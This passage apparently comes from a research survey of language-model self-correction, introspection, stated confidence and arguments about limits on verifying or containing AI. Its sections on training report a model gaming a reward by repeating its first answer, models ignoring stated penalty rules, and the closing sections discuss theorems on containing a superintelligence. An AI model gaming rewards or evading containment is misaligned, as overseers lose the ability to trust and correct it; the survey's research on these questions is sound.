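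Without the labels, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its mathematics answers. When it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Its common-sense score fell much further, probably because the wrong options often look relevant and asking the model to review its answer can suggest that its first choice was a mistake.

Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in earlier work, an unfair comparison and a poor first instruction. In the comparison, three copies of a model that debated their answers, using nine responses in all, got 83.0 percent of the mathematics problems right, but a majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2 percent. The poor instruction was in a study of a writing task with required words, which had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67 percent. The study had explained the task better when requesting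 a revision than when requesting the first answer. With a clear instruction from the start, the first answers scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) claimed instead that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is zero. But Huang and colleagues had already tested Llama 2 at zero temperature with a prompt that said the answer could be correct or incorrect, and its mathematics score fell from 62.0 to 43.5 percent after one review. The two conditions may help, but they aren't enough for every model. The later paper also covered only four models and gave no error bars.

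### Teaching a model when to revise

Training might make a model better at correcting its own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer competition mathematics problems twice. This method makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. Before training, the model got 52.6 percent of its first answers right but only 41.4 percent of its second answers.

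Rewarding correct second answers wasn't enough to teach the model to revise. It could get the reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, and that is roughly what happened. Kumar and colleagues therefore first trained the model to improve its second answer while keeping its first close to what it would have written before training. They then rewarded both answers and added a bonus to the second, equal to a constant times the change in correctness. If the constant is 2, for example, the second answer gets 3 points for fixing a mistake, 1 for keeping a correct answer, 0 for leaving a mistake in place and −2 for replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

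After this training, 60.0 percent of first answers and 64.4 percent of second answers were correct. Revising now raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas before the training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. Most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. The model spoiled a correct answer on 1.4 percent of problems, down from 15.8, and fixed a wrong one on 5.8 percent, up from 4.6. With the same method, Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain from revising on a programming test rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

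Kumar and colleagues describe their training data as entirely self-generated, but this is true only of the attempts. The rewards came from comparing each answer with a known correct one or, for programs, from running test cases. The model therefore had an external reference during training but not when it later answered new problems. Similarly, a thermometer that has been calibrated against a standard can measure temperatures without the standard, but can't be used to check its own calibration.

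### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by testing the same error in two places. One version puts the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, in the user's message. The other puts it in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues.

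Tsui defines a model's "blind spot" as the share of its accuracy that is lost when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80 percent of cases when the error is the user's, but in only 20 percent when it is the model's own, has a blind spot of 75 percent. The average across 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. This word contains no information about what went wrong, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. All the test items contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

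Tsui traces the problem largely to training examples. Ordinary example answers are polished, and most contain no words like "wait" or "but" that tend to introduce a correction. Answers written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, each contain dozens or hundreds of these words. Training one model on 5,306 such answers reduced its blind spot by 76 percent, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. One of them did slightly better with errors in its own text than with errors in other text, reaching the right answer 91.6 percent of the time compared with 88.9 percent. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that nobody had yet formally explained why writing an error should make it harder to detect.

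The effect is much smaller for mistakes that models make themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, perhaps because they didn't know enough to catch the rest. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having a model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears as its own. That should help with errors the model can recognise, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge, and Tsui's figures suggest that many errors would remain.

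### What reasoning models do after a first answer

Reasoning models often keep writing after they reach an answer, using phrases that look like self-checking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next.

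More than 90 percent of the passes after the first answer kept the same answer or restated a correct one in another form. For most models, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on solutions that contained either one possible answer or six. Training on solutions with six answers gave accuracy about 4 points higher, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Training on examples of rechecking seems mainly to have made the models better at solving problems. But these figures don't count mistakes that a model fixes before it reaches its first answer, and Tsui's results suggest that reasoning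 models do fix some.

One reason for the small gains may be that a good model's remaining mistakes are hard to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It hypothesizes that the stronger model's errors are "deeper". On a more open-ended task, *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that a second attempt raised scores, but 85 percent of these attempts repeated the same kind of error. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models.

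The results are better when a model can check its answer against explicit conditions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer models on a logic task called SAT in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). The model must assign true or false to each of several statements so that they meet a list of conditions, such as "A or B is true" and "A is false or C is true." Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. After revision, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97 to 100. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1 percent of cases.

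On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.75 percent of its answers and spoiled 13.25 percent. In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, it changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns and its score fell. Averaged over all five models, revision still helped on every test, so the title of Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper no longer holds as a general claim. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote that used the same number of responses, a comparison Huang and colleagues had asked for. These figures also may not hold for the stronger models released since.

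### Training a model to grade its own proofs

A mathematical proof is harder to check than a SAT solution because there is no short list of conditions to go through. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They tried to teach the model to grade as strictly as the verifier.

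The grading standard came from mathematicians, who scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete, ½ for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. Shao and colleagues trained the verifier to give the same scores. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the correct low score while reporting faults that weren't there, so the mathematicians also scored its criticisms. The researchers used these scores to train a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real.

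The model then learned to write a proof followed by its own assessment of that proof. The proof's score made up 76 percent of the reward, and the assessment's accuracy made up the other 24 percent. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the model earns 0.24 if it also gives the proof 0 and correctly explains why, but nothing if it gives itself full marks. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

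In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human graders with repeated automatic checks. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and a reported fault counted only if most second-level checks confirmed it. A proof with no confirmed faults counted as correct. This works well for faults that the verifier catches on only some attempts, but more attempts won't help with a kind of fault it misses every time, just as using three copies of a component won't protect against a design mistake they share. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

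In its hardest test, the finished model worked without the separate verifier. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem, criticised each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it couldn't complete a proof, it usually identified what was wrong. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to find its own errors using a standard that people supplied during training.

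### When a model can learn from its own judgments

Could a model improve itself without such a standard? Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied models that generate many answers, check them, and then train on the ones they approve. They measured what they call the generation–verification gap, which is how much better the answers are, on average, after the check has filtered them:

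gap = quality of the answers the check favours − quality of all the answers.

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and is right 60 times. Its check approves 50 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. About 71 percent of the approved answers are right, compared with 60 percent of all answers, so the gap is about 11 points. If the check had approved half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 60 percent of the approved answers would be right and the gap would be zero. The gap is positive only if the check approves right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

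The model's answers must also vary, since otherwise there is nothing to choose between, and training has to preserve the advantage of the approved answers. When these conditions hold, the model can learn, without any new facts, to do in one step what previously took an answer and a check.

The gap almost disappears for factual questions. The largest Qwen2 model that Song and colleagues tested answered 41 percent of trivia questions correctly, but its gap was less than 1 point. A model that has learned the wrong capital of a country will probably approve that answer when it checks. The same model solved 8.8 percent of small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, and had a gap of 17 points. Smaller versions had almost no gap, so an easy check helps only a model that can carry it out. When Song and colleagues used one model to check another, more capable checkers produced larger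 gaps.

Repeating the process soon stops working. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The example above shows how this can happen if the check always approves the same 20 wrong answers. Once the model has learned to give only answers the check approves, about 71 percent of them are right, but the check can't improve them further because it approves them all.

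### Training on one's own outputs

A model that trains on its own answers can get worse if nothing checks them. Suppose it gives a rare but correct answer once in every 100 attempts on average, and its next version learns from a random sample of 100. The chance that the rare answer is missing from the sample is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it is missing and the new version copies the sample exactly, neither that version nor any trained on its outputs will give the answer again. Over many rounds, more and more rare answers disappear this way.

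Fresh data can bring back rare answers that the model has lost. If 50 of the 100 examples in each round come from the original source, the rare answer has about a 40 percent chance of reappearing in any round, even after the model has stopped giving it. A reliable checker can remove wrong answers before the model learns from them, but it can't restore an answer that the model no longer gives, because it can only choose among the answers it receives. Song and colleagues cite earlier studies that found both the benefit of a reliable checker and the decline.

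A model that checks its own answers may even speed up the loss. In Song and colleagues' experiments, self-training made a model more likely to find a right answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many. They suggest that the model failed to recognise some rare correct answers and so settled on wrong ones.

### A critic that is right 920 times in 1,000

A model that has learned to judge its own work will sometimes reject a conclusion it would otherwise have kept. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Agolli (2026) argues that the seemingly obvious rule of dropping such a conclusion, which he calls the veto, can make an agent worse at telling good reasoning from bad. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while judging that it isn't justified in believing it.

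In Agolli's example, an agent reads some software and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit it. A reviewer with an excellent record finds no specific mistake but warns that investigations like this one are usually faulty. When the agent assesses its own work, it accepts the warning and judges its conclusion unjustified.

Suppose the agent receives such a warning about 1,000 conclusions, 900 reached by faulty reasoning and 100 by sound reasoning. It gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps, loses a point for each faulty one it keeps, and scores nothing for those it drops. If it can't tell the sound conclusions from the faulty ones, it should drop them all, because keeping them all would score −800.

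Now suppose the part of the agent that decides what to keep also uses an internal signal, such as a level of confidence, that its self-assessment can't access. The signal is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the faulty ones. Keeping only those 140 conclusions scores 95 − 45 = 50. The self-assessment relies on something else, such as a quick test of the disputed step, and approves a conclusion only if the test is favourable. Agolli supposes that the cases divide as follows:

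| Signal | Quick test | Sound | Faulty | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | favourable | 38 | 1 | keep | approve |
| present | unfavourable | 57 | 44 | keep | reject |
| absent | favourable | 2 | 19 | drop | approve |
| absent | unfavourable | 3 | 836 | drop | reject |

The self-assessment is right in 920 cases, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 faulty ones. Most of these cases are in the last row, where the agent would have dropped the conclusion anyway. A veto changes the outcome only in the second row, where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those 101 cases, so applying the veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37.

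The criticism is still useful. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 it rejects in its self-assessment are faulty, compared with one of the 39 it approves. Suppose reporting a sound conclusion earns one point, reporting a faulty one loses one point, and each check before reporting deducts 0.2 points. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them all and reporting only the sound ones would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. So the agent does best to keep these conclusions for now and check them before anyone relies on them.

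### Why a disagreement doesn't show what to repair

In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent finds two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. The conflict looks the same as in the software case, but here it is the conclusion that needs correcting.

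Agolli shows that statistics about conflicts can't settle the matter either. Two agents could each receive 1,000 warnings, 900 of them accurate, and each keep 140 conclusions while their self-assessments reject everything. If 95 of the first agent's conclusions are sound, a veto lowers its score from 50 to zero. If only 45 of the second agent's are sound, a veto raises its score from −50 to zero. The agents have the same number of conflicts and equally accurate warnings, but they need opposite repairs. A bacterium has a similar problem when neither strand of its DNA is tagged.

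Training the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree doesn't solve this. The agent can earn the reward by dropping whatever its self-assessment rejects, or by approving whatever it keeps. In the second case, the self-assessment adds nothing to the agent's decisions, and the useful distinction between the 39 approved conclusions and the 101 disputed ones disappears. Agolli cites experiments in which related rewards failed, though none specifically rewarded agreement between conclusions and self-assessments. When models were rewarded according to their own grades, the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy. When a model was trained for a long time on its own majority votes, its performance collapsed.

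A better repair would give the self-assessment access to the signal and keep its own tests. The self-assessment would then rate the 101 disputed conclusions as more likely sound than not, since 57 of them are sound. This would remove the conflict and let the agent keep all 101, though it could still mark them for checking.

Agolli's result depends on invented numbers. The agent does better than it would by dropping everything only if the signal is more than nine times as likely in sound cases as in faulty ones. In the example, it is 19 times as likely. Agolli also assumes that keeping a faulty conclusion does as much harm as keeping a sound one does good. If it did more than about 1.3 times as much harm, the 44 faulty conclusions in the second row would outweigh the 57 sound ones, and the veto would improve the score. For an agent that judges whether a dose of medicine is safe, a mistake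 could easily do that much harm.

Nobody has yet shown that a current AI system fits the example, as Agolli accepts. There is evidence that models contain information about their errors that they don't report, but this evidence concerns whether their answers are correct. That isn't enough, because a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. The signal must also remain useful after a credible warning and be inaccessible to the self-assessment.

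Even so, the argument shows that a self-assessment's overall accuracy isn't enough to justify a veto. Agolli would require evidence that the veto improves the agent's decisions about conclusions it would otherwise keep. To collect it, someone has to check whether the reasoning in those cases was sound, using neither the agent's conclusion nor its self-assessment.

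## What language models can report about their own internal states (2024–2026)

Agolli's argument depends on a signal that guides a model's decisions but doesn't reach its self-assessment. Whether real models have such signals is partly a question about introspection, which here means reporting on an internal state in a way that depends on that state and not only on general knowledge. A model can describe its inner workings convincingly without introspecting, because its training text includes many people's descriptions of their own.

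### Telling introspection from a good guess

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The reply "I am a language model" is accurate but fails the second requirement, because the model learned it in training and would give it whatever its internal state. The state must also influence the report through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. A model that has written three paragraphs about the sea can infer from them that it is preoccupied with the sea, but any other reader could infer the same.

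Lindsey also requires that the model represent its own state before reporting it, which is harder to test. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that is now the most likely next word. The report would be accurate and would depend on the state, but the model would have had no representation of being in that state before it finished the sentence. Lindsey tests for this indirectly by asking whether the model detects anything unusual, since a tendency to produce "love" doesn't by itself lead it to answer yes.

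In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's reports about itself with another model's reports about it. They define a fact as known by introspection if the model reports it correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. A model's report that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers would not count if the training data included many corrections of its multiplication, because the other model could draw the same conclusion.

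### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of the output they would give to a prompt, such as the output's second character or whether it would be an even number. They didn't ask for the output itself, because a model could get that right by just responding to the prompt. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

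Before training, GPT-4o got 32.6 percent of these questions right, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, it got 49.4 percent right on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same number of examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, predicted GPT-4o with only 36.6 percent accuracy. Llama also predicted itself more accurately (48.5 percent) than GPT-4o predicted it (31.8 percent), even though GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

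Models trained to predict their own behaviour also learned how likely their different answers were, although the training examples gave only the most likely answer. For example, if a model asked to name an animal produces "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, the second letter is "a" 70 percent of the time. On questions like this, self-training reduced the average error in Llama's probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while a different model trained to predict Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 examples from another model, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent, although it had received no new examples of self-prediction.

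Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", for example, a model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This is like running a fresh copy of a program on some other input, which none of the impossibility theorems rules out. Self-simulation gives the model no lasting advantage, because anyone with the model can run it on the prompt and read the answer. Binder and colleagues accept that their tasks therefore have no practical use.

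The advantage disappeared in several other tests. Llama predicted with 74.5 percent accuracy whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, at 76.5 percent. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so this behaviour follows a pattern that an outsider can learn just as well. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself. No model did better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review it would write or the name of a story's main character.

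Long outputs are hard for a model to simulate because it makes one pass through its layers for each word or part of a word. Writing a review takes hundreds of passes, but a model that has to predict the review's sentiment immediately has only one. It could write the review first and then classify its sentiment, but its answer would then rely on text that any other reader could also use.

### Injected concepts

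Lindsey changed a language model's internal state to test whether the model's reports depend on that state. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey found the pattern for bread by recording the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Adding this pattern to the activations at one layer injects the concept into a different conversation. During the injection, Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

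To succeed, the model had to reply coherently, detect the injection before mentioning the injected word, and name the concept. If detection could come after the word, a model could infer the injection from its own text, as one did after writing "amphitheaters" in the wrong place.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when a concept was injected at a suitable strength and at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Guessing would almost never produce the right concept, so the successes are good evidence that the model's correct reports depended on the injection.

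The same injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, which suggests that they didn't simply make it more likely to say yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model said yes to get a chance to talk about the concept. When invited to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the model reported detections at about the same rate, 18 percent.

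Detecting an injection seems to be partly separate from identifying it. Strong random patterns, which stand for no known concept, led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no obvious pattern. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that such introspection doesn't depend on the content. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses much the same question as Lindsey and rejects replies that treat the injected word as a physical object. Even a successful reply may contain invented details. For example, the experiment can't confirm Opus 4.1's description of an injected thought as "overly intense".

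This ability would be an unreliable way to detect disturbed internal states. A model that falsely reports an injection 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of making no false reports in 100 trials, so the true rate could be that high. If one conversation in 1,000 involved a disturbed internal state, a model with a 20 percent detection rate and a 3 percent false alarm rate would produce about 150 false alarms for every real detection. The real detection rate might also be lower, since Lindsey told the model what to look for. When the model was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of its 50 replies suggested introspection.

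In another experiment, closer to self-repair, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The model seems to compare what it wrote with a trace of its earlier state, much as Wu and Xiao's agents compared a message with the one they had meant to send. The earlier state serves as an external reference when only the text has been altered, but not when the earlier state has been altered too.

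### What others can read from the inside

A probe is a simple program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the model's answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues compared probes with several other ways of finding a model's errors, including asking the model whether its answer was true. Agolli reports that for one model on one set of questions, the probe scored 0.85 and the model's own assessment scored 0.74.

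The score, called AUROC, measures how well a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Suppose a method gives two correct answers ratings of 9 and 6, and two wrong answers ratings of 7 and 2. The correct answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the score is 0.75. Rating at random gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect method scores 1. So if we pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, the probe rates the correct one higher 85 percent of the time, and the model's own assessment does so 74 percent of the time.

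The gap shows that the activations contained information about errors that the model didn't use in its report. The model might still be able to use it, since the probes were trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and the model may need similar training to match their accuracy. The probes also transferred poorly to other sets of questions, where most of their success could have come from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer.

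Some errors may be almost undetectable in a model's activations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true. Detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 on invented answers that had little connection to the question. For the Llama model, they scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on false answers produced through the same kind of recall as true ones. Naming Sydney as Australia's capital is probably an error of this second kind. If a model has learned a falsehood in the same way as a fact, we shouldn't expect either a probe or the model's own report to distinguish them reliably.

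### Confidence in numbers, words and actions

A model's confidence can appear in the probabilities it gives to possible answers, in what it states when asked, and in whether it answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7 percent right. When they repeated the questions with an option to abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent and got 69.1 percent of the rest right.

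The model's earlier probabilities were a much better predictor of when it would abstain than the difficulty of the question was. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 percent. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that abstention followed internal confidence more closely than it followed the objective difficulty of the task.

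To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when they pushed its activations toward low confidence, and on 7.0 percent when they pushed them toward high confidence. However, the experiment doesn't completely isolate confidence. They built the activation pattern used for these changes by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with cases where it only slightly preferred answering, so the pattern may also have directly affected the choice to abstain.

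Models can also express this confidence in words. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict when models would abstain, even after accounting for the probabilities, although it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether stated confidence is only a readout of the probabilities or a separate evaluation of the answer.

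A third possibility is that stated confidence mostly expresses a model's readiness to commit to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer much better than whether the answer was right. The part of stated confidence that the probabilities didn't explain had almost no relation to correctness. If so, a model that reports 90 percent may be accurately reporting its own readiness to commit, but people can easily misread the figure as the chance that the answer is right.

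Stated confidence can also fail to guide action. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. A model with confidence *c* should expect *c* − λ(1 − *c*) points from answering, which is above zero only if

*c* > λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its confidence is above about 91 percent, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is above 99 percent. But the models answered nearly every question regardless of the penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67 percent, and only about a quarter of its decisions followed the rule. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

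The missing step, applying the rule to the stated confidence, takes one line of arithmetic. When Wang and colleagues did this themselves, all ten models scored better, but still below the zero they would have got by never answering. The stated confidence was also far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91 percent and differed from the model's actual accuracy by 84 points on average.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who also found that models abstained more when told to answer only above a given confidence threshold. The instructions may explain the difference, because Kumaran and colleagues told their models the threshold, while Wang and colleagues' models had to work it out from the penalty. Wording also matters, since one version of the instruction had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B until the threshold reached 80 percent. Kumaran and colleagues therefore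 tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal representations a model can report. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they looked for a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They found these patterns by calculating how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, and averaging the result over 1,000 texts. The averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, rather than what it happens to produce in one text. They call the set of combinations of a few of these patterns the J-space.

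In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic researchers tested whether reports come from these patterns. They asked Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby.

Claude also uses the patterns in reasoning. It normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but its pattern becomes active before Claude answers, and replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Without the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

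A third replacement shows that a model's report can differ from its behaviour. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. The part of the model that continued the passage evidently didn't depend on the representation used for the report, so a fault in either could leave the other unchanged.

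According to Anthropic, the J-space can hold only a few dozen concepts at once, and more than nine tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside it. Other representations are harder for the model to report. Some of this follows from the method, which looked for patterns that lead to words. The method is also approximate, finds only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary (usually a word or part of one), and produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A concept it misses may therefore still be present in the model.

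Training can change what the J-space contains. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" became active in its J-space. Removing those patterns undid most of the improvement. This effect is useful for shaping behaviour, but it complicates training models to explain themselves. If a model's explanations match its internal states better after training, the explanations may have become more accurate, or the training may have changed the states to fit them.

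### Which failures better training could remove

The counting argument rules out a complete report in a few words. Suppose one layer holds 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each for the current word, or 80,000 bits. A report of 100 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry about 1,660 bits, so many different states must lead to the same report. A report of about 4,800 words could hold all 80,000 bits, but the model would be in a new state by the time it finished writing. This fits Breuer's theorem about observers inside the systems they measure, and Wolpert's result that a complete self-description always comes late.

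Some short reports are impossible too. Like Wolpert's device with the lamp, a model can't correctly answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?"

Neither limit explains why Opus 4.1 missed about 80 percent of injected concepts. Detecting a concept requires only a yes-or-no answer, and naming one of 50 concepts takes fewer than six bits. The results also vary with training in a way that doesn't follow from any theorem. Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, did no better than chance at detecting injections. Some versions of Claude with different later training often reported injections that hadn't happened. Self-prediction improved with practice. The models that ignored a penalty already had the figure they needed to respond to it. All of these failures could shrink or disappear in newer models.

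Training a model to report its internal states more accurately won't expose learned falsehoods if the model represents them the same way it represents facts. The model could correctly report that it is recalling a well-learned answer even if the answer is wrong. No theorem rules out correcting such an error, but doing so takes information that the error hasn't affected, such as an atlas entry if the error is about geography.

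Training a model to give better reports also requires knowing what the correct report would have been. Lindsey knew because the experiment had inserted the concept into the model, and Binder and colleagues could run the model and observe its behavior. For a state that arises by itself, such as the reason a model chose one plan over another, researchers must first infer the answer with probes or similar tools, and a model trained on their answers can learn their mistakes too.

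## What the limits imply for outside oversight of AI (2016–2026)

Researchers who train a model to report on itself rely on their own judgement of what the correct report would be. Anyone deciding whether an AI system is safe to use is in a similar position. Since 2016, several writers have argued from computability theory that nobody can guarantee such a decision is correct. Their main theorems are sound, but these theorems limit a system's checks on itself as much as anyone else's checks on it, so the case for outside oversight has to rest on the other limits.

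### Arguments that nobody can guarantee safety

Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) begins with the people and programs that check mathematical proofs. Every checker needs another checker, and Yampolskiy observed that this series usually ends with a person whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A program that verified itself would end the series sooner, but an error in it might make it report that it is correct. Yampolskiy concluded that more checking can raise the probability that a proof or program is right, but never to 100 percent. For example, if each reviewer independently misses a given error one time in ten, three reviewers all miss it one time in 1,000.

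Yampolskiy then argued that nobody can verify AI, because an AI system can act as a verifier and nobody can fully verify a verifier. The same argument would apply to a pocket calculator, which can verify sums. Because it rules out certainty about everything, it gives no particular reason to distrust AI. He also suggested, without proof, that systems become harder to control and verify as they become more capable, which may be true.

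In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made a more precise argument. Suppose a test could always determine whether running a given program on given data would harm people. For any program T and any input, we can write a new program that first runs T on that input, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T halts. The test would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

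Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. These assumptions don't show that nobody could prove a particular superintelligence safe. A laptop can also run any program, given enough memory, and engineers still prove things about the programs they install on it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, claiming that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But a computer that could run any program might only ever run a ten-bit counter, which is easy to predict.

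The definition of containment in this argument also requires the control to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it wouldn't. A control that stopped everything would prevent all harm but fail the second requirement. So the theorem rules out a control that always tells harmful actions from harmless ones, but a more cautious control is still possible. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), claims only that "total containment" is impossible, and accepts that an approximate test might have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

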